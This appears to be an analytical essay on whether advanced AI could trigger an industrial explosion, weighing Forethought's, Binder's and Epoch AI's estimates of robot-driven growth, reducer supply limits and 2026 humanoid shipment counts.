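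In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task was holding up the rest. ASML did something similar when it looked for ways to build its lithography machines faster. Targeting bottlenecks works well when the delay comes from queues or poor organisation, but less well when it comes from a cell or crop that grows at its own speed.

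Coey also points out that the model has no separate stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human population, and no way for AI research to speed itself up. Adding both would make cognitive work abundant sooner, but wouldn't by itself raise the limit that physical work sets on output. In the production function with an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying remote labour by a million raises output by only half.

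### A forecast for 2030

In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that by 2030 AI would advance research done on computers more than research that needs physical experiments. By late 2026 the gap was already wide. Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof. By OpenAI's count, its model had fully solved more than 200 open problems in mathematics. As of October, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

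The forecast has been right about the direction so far, although part of the gap comes from how long it takes to recognise success. A computer can check a proof within a day, but doctors would need years to find out whether a drug that AI designed in 2025 was excellent.

Most medical results that arrive by 2030 will depend on drugs already in trials, such as rentosertib. A drug that entered its first human trial in 2027 would have to complete all three phases at close to the fastest usual pace to finish by then. Better AI in 2027 or 2028 can therefore do little to change how many new medicines reach patients by 2030. Results in materials science and cell biology will test the forecast sooner, because many experiments in those fields take hours or days, and laboratories could run hundreds of rounds before 2030.

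## Robots that build robots

In economic models with a physical bottleneck, output levels off because physical work needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots that worked as well as people would remove that limit, because factories could build more of them. An industrial explosion is hypothesised runaway growth in physical production that begins once robots and factories can make more robots and factories. It wouldn't speed up slow biological processes, but it could supply more laboratories, chip factories and power stations.

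### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides the process into three stages:

- AI-directed human labour. AI does the planning and people do the physical work. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch each job and advise them as they went.
- Fully autonomous robot factories. Robots take over the physical work, including making robots. No single robot would copy itself, but a network of factories would make all the parts and machines it needed to expand.
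- Nanotechnology. Molecular machines, if they prove feasible, could copy themselves faster than large machines can.

Forethought expects the process of robots building robots to start later than runaway progress in AI software and to move more slowly. A company can copy software at once, but even with a perfect robot design, it would take years to build millions of robots. Data on physical tasks are also expensive to collect. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

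AI-directed labour needs no new robots, so it could come first. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and *The industrial explosion*, a forum version of the same text, says this could happen within a few years. Forethought reached this estimate by multiplying three factors, each of which looks high.

| Factor | Forethought's estimate | A more cautious estimate |
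|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 12, rounded to 10 | 2.9 |

The factor of two for workers is based on two studies cited in *The industrial explosion*. They imply that a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 or 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Using a factor of two therefore means assuming that AI could raise everyone slightly above that level. People can learn better methods from good advice, but it can't give them strength or the manual skill that comes with practice, and it does little for someone whose machine sets the pace.

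For firms, Forethought relies on three papers in which a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a much lower figure in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. In American manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could supply, such as better management and research. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by about 15%, or by about 20% if the comparison is with firms two standard deviations above average, as in Forethought's papers.

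The manual workforce could double only if AI could take over half of all jobs and everyone in those jobs switched to manual work. If AI can take over only remote jobs, and these are a third of the total, the manual workforce can grow to at most 1.5 times its current size. The new workers would also need machines, although many factories run a single shift and could add a second one using the same equipment.

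Multiplying the cautious estimates gives a gain of about threefold, which may be too high because well-run firms tend to have better workers and the first two factors partly overlap. More output would also need more ore and electricity. Still, an economy growing at 2% a year takes more than 50 years to triple, so AI-directed labour could matter a great deal even if the gain is far below tenfold.

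### How fast factories could copy themselves

Once robots replace workers, the speed of growth depends on how quickly factories and machines can produce their own replacements. Forethought estimates this from American manufacturing in 2022, which had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value (the value of its output minus what it bought from other industries).

time to make a second set of capital = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

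Forethought prints this ratio upside down and gives the amounts in billions, but its answer of about two years is right for the corrected figures. The calculation assumes that the new equipment stands idle until the second set is complete. If each new machine starts work at once and its output is reinvested continuously, growth compounds:

doubling time = ln 2 × 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.4 years

Neither figure allows for wear. If 8% of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 years. Forethought also adjusts for the time needed to build complex factories, often more than a year, and for the cost of labour, which the calculation leaves out. Both would lengthen the doubling time, but robots could shorten it by working day and night, and AI could by managing the factories better. Forethought's final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

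Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost, though it gives this estimate less weight. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive an hour would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly, Forethought again arrives at about a year.

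Building another robot takes more than earning back the price of the first, because the factories, mines and power stations that supply the parts must also expand. The calculation from value added has a similar gap, because it counts the capital in factories but not in the industries that sell them ore, electricity and transport.

### Binder's input–output model

Input–output analysis uses tables that record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) combines such tables with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at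 a competitive cost.

A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how the method works. It has 100 machines, which can work in steel mills or in workshops. Each machine in a mill makes six tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year, each of which takes three tonnes of steel.

With 50 machines in mills and 50 in workshops, the mills make 300 tonnes of steel a year, which is exactly what the workshops need to build 100 new machines. The economy therefore doubles in a year. Moving machines from mills to workshops, or the reverse, would slow growth because the economy would be short of either steel or workshop capacity. Someone who looked only at the workshops would see each machine build another in six months and would expect growth twice as fast.

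The starting mix matters too. Suppose 90 of the 100 machines are in mills that supply other customers, nobody can move them, and all new machines go to the workshops at the end of each year.

| Year | Machines in mills | Machines in workshops | New machines made | Growth in all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 100% |

The economy doubles every year only once it has enough workshops. Before that, it grows slowly even though it reinvests everything.

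Binder does the same calculation for 402 American industries using 2017 production methods, adding the robots and computer chips that would replace workers. If the economy reinvested everything it produced, its output would double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If half of output went to consumption, the doubling time would be 20 months.

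These results measure physical output, not its value in dollars, and they describe an economy that mostly makes machinery, materials and energy. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly. But in his fuller account, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the same rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years if plants are used as much as they are today.

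Natural resources slow growth less than one might expect. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could afford to use much poorer ores. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

### The slow first years

The real economy resembles the example with too few workshops. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services, but few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the change industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy output takes about four years to double, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital, and then doubles again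 in about two more years.

Taking apart existing buildings and equipment barely helps, since people are using most of them and a house contains little that a factory needs. The time it takes to double output also depends only weakly on the share of output that investors devote to the robot economy. In a simplified version of the model, doubling takes about five years if they invest 13% of GDP and about twelve if they invest only 0.1%, because the robot economy reinvests its own growing output.

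Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise during this boom, as investors compete for machinery and builders. More people might work in factories than before. So if AI became able to do all physical work tomorrow, a laboratory waiting for a new building might wait longer at first.

### Why construction time matters more as growth speeds up

The doubling time could shorten as people and AI improve the technology. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years.

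Forethought uses animals to judge how fast robots could eventually double in number. Rats can do so in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so robot doublings might one day take days or weeks. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses the case for weekly doublings.

Such speeds require building times to shrink as well. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a formula for an economy in which new capital starts work only after a delay:

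growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Here a is the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year. At the first value of a in the table, capital would double in one year if there were no delay. The later values represent more productive machines, while the delay stays at six months.

| Productivity of machines | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
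|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 12 months | 16 months |
| 4 times | 3 months | 6 months |
| 16 times | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 48 times | 1 week | 2 months |

At the starting level of productivity, the delay adds only a third to the doubling time. With machines 48 times as productive, it makes growth about eight times slower. Latency would therefore become the main limit again, this time on industry as a whole. Robots working around the clock could shorten construction, but concrete would still need time to harden and furnace linings to cure.

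Growth could also speed up without new technology. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if companies stopped building offices, used cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and returned to some older methods. For example, steel mills in 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne, which would be worthwhile if robots made labour cheap.

### Whether capable AI would bring capable robots

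All these growth rates assume that robots can do the work. Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot, because some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He also says the hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through robots. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch.

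Remote control shows that a machine can do skilled physical work under a competent operator. But as Binder acknowledges, people have used it only where an operator couldn't be present, so it is weaker evidence that robots could do ordinary factory work quickly and cheaply. The example of someone welding with a hook is also limited, because that person still has a shoulder, an elbow and usually another hand.

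Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics depends on more than intelligence. It says most forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that a superintelligent AI would "solve robotics" but don't specify what it would have to solve. One obstacle is a lack of training data. A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but nobody has recorded most physical work in a form that a robot can learn from. Robots in use would produce such recordings, but companies have little reason to buy many of them until they are useful.

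Events up to late 2026 fit both views. AI does a large share of software work and can prove famous theorems, while robots remain far behind people at general physical work. This shows that skill at mathematics doesn't automatically bring physical skill. It doesn't refute Binder, because he was writing about an AI that can do all remote work and considers current systems well short of that.

### Tasks that still need people

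Binder also argues that it would matter little if robots couldn't do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

This is consistent with the weak links of Jones and Tonetti. Binder's argument still puts a ceiling on output, which is high because the share of labour that still needs people is small. If that share is a fifth instead of a twentieth, the ceiling falls from 20 times to five times. Binder also assumes that anyone can learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks make up 5% of work and only a tenth of workers could do them, the number of people doing them could only double, so output could also only double. Repairing a precision machine or getting a chip factory to a good yield might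 be such tasks.

Some machines could also remain in short supply. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader suspects that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be very hard. Binder, who had not studied the question in detail, replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could start making more of them earlier to make up for long production times. ASML's plans would raise its output of EUV machines by only about 30% a year.

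Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but thinks the analysis gives very little information about how likely one is. That seems fair, because the input–output tables are good evidence about how much machinery it takes to make more machinery but contain no information about when a robot will be able to do an electrician's job.

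### How quickly people could scale up robot production

Epoch AI examined how many robots today's industry could make. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Companies made about 570,000 industrial robot arms, a more established product, and production of these was doubling about every eight years.

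In the study's scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so demand for them is almost unlimited. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing car factory in the United States takes 6 to 10 months.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take about 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. Those numbers are small for a large economy, so a shortage of assembly workers would probably not be the main problem.

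The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The study's standard humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type a year and about 2 million of the second, so either supply would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year, even if nobody else bought any reducers. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

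Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips because they don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Manufacturers might also need fewer reducers, since better software has let some robots do precise work with simple grippers.

The study looked at earlier surges in demand to see how quickly production can respond. The last column shows the study's growth rates as doubling times.

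| Product | Yearly growth before the surge | Yearly growth during it | Doubling time during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
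| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Output of some wartime products doubled faster than Binder's whole economy would. This was possible because governments diverted car factories, workers and materials from other uses. A single product can outgrow the economy this way until little is left to divert, but total industrial output can't grow this way.

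Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber was well above this range and the drones somewhat below it, so the range depends on which cases are included. If the surge came at the end of 2027, this method would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Their analysis of factories and parts gives a lower estimate because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if the supply of reducers grows quickly. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

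### How far the two forecasts disagree

In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, more than 20 million robots are in use about four years after full automation, and hundreds of millions after eight. To reach 20 million in four years with production doubling every year, industry would need an annual output of about 7 million robots after three years. That is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after three years of surging demand, but well above what they call clearly achievable.

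Different assumptions explain much of the remaining difference. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. They expect such robots to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work from the start, and his model has no early period when investors hesitate or the first automated factories go wrong. The Epoch study also stops after three years, while Binder's fastest growth begins after about four.

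Robots would probably speed up robot production more by building factories, making machine tools and producing reducers than by doing final assembly. Those earlier steps limit production in Epoch's forecast, whereas even 120,000 assembly workers would equal only about 1% of a year's output of 10 million robots.

On either forecast, robots would remain scarce for several years after they became good enough to replace manual workers. Laboratories and chip factories would have to compete for them with every other employer of manual labour.

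### Robots in late 2026

Humanoid robot production grew quickly in 2026, but the exact rate is unknown. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three counts for the first half of the year. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports another, from the research firm IDC. The highest count comes from a Chinese industry report described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

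| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Whose robots |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | All makers |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | All makers |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | All makers |
| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| The Chinese industry report | More than 40,000 | Chinese makers |

The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. Even the lowest figure for these six months is above Epoch's estimate for the whole of 2025, and IDC's figure of 432% growth in a year is equivalent to doubling every five months. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley had raised its full-year forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 humanoids. All these numbers are far below the 500,000 a year that the supply of reducers would allow.

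According to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026), Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and customers might receive the first ones in 2027. The company calls this an "Early Ramp" and has given no production target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026).

Tesla is also building a robot factory in Texas. Construction began at the end of March, and most of the main steel structure was up by September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026). The long-term plan is to make 10 million robots a year there. If the robots used the Epoch study's standard design, that would take 20 times the world's present output of the two scarcest types of reducer.

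It is less clear how much useful work the robots do. In April Denain and Rivière wrote that most humanoids couldn't do much. In August Binder gave folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what robots could do. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes manufacturers putting humanoids to work on trial factory lines. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more industrial use.

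According to Tao and Zhang, the Chinese industry report goes further and says humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use. Its evidence includes shipments, which count a robot bought for a trade show the same as one that works a full shift. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that production has exceeded proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Repeat orders from factories that have already tried the robots would be better evidence than shipments.
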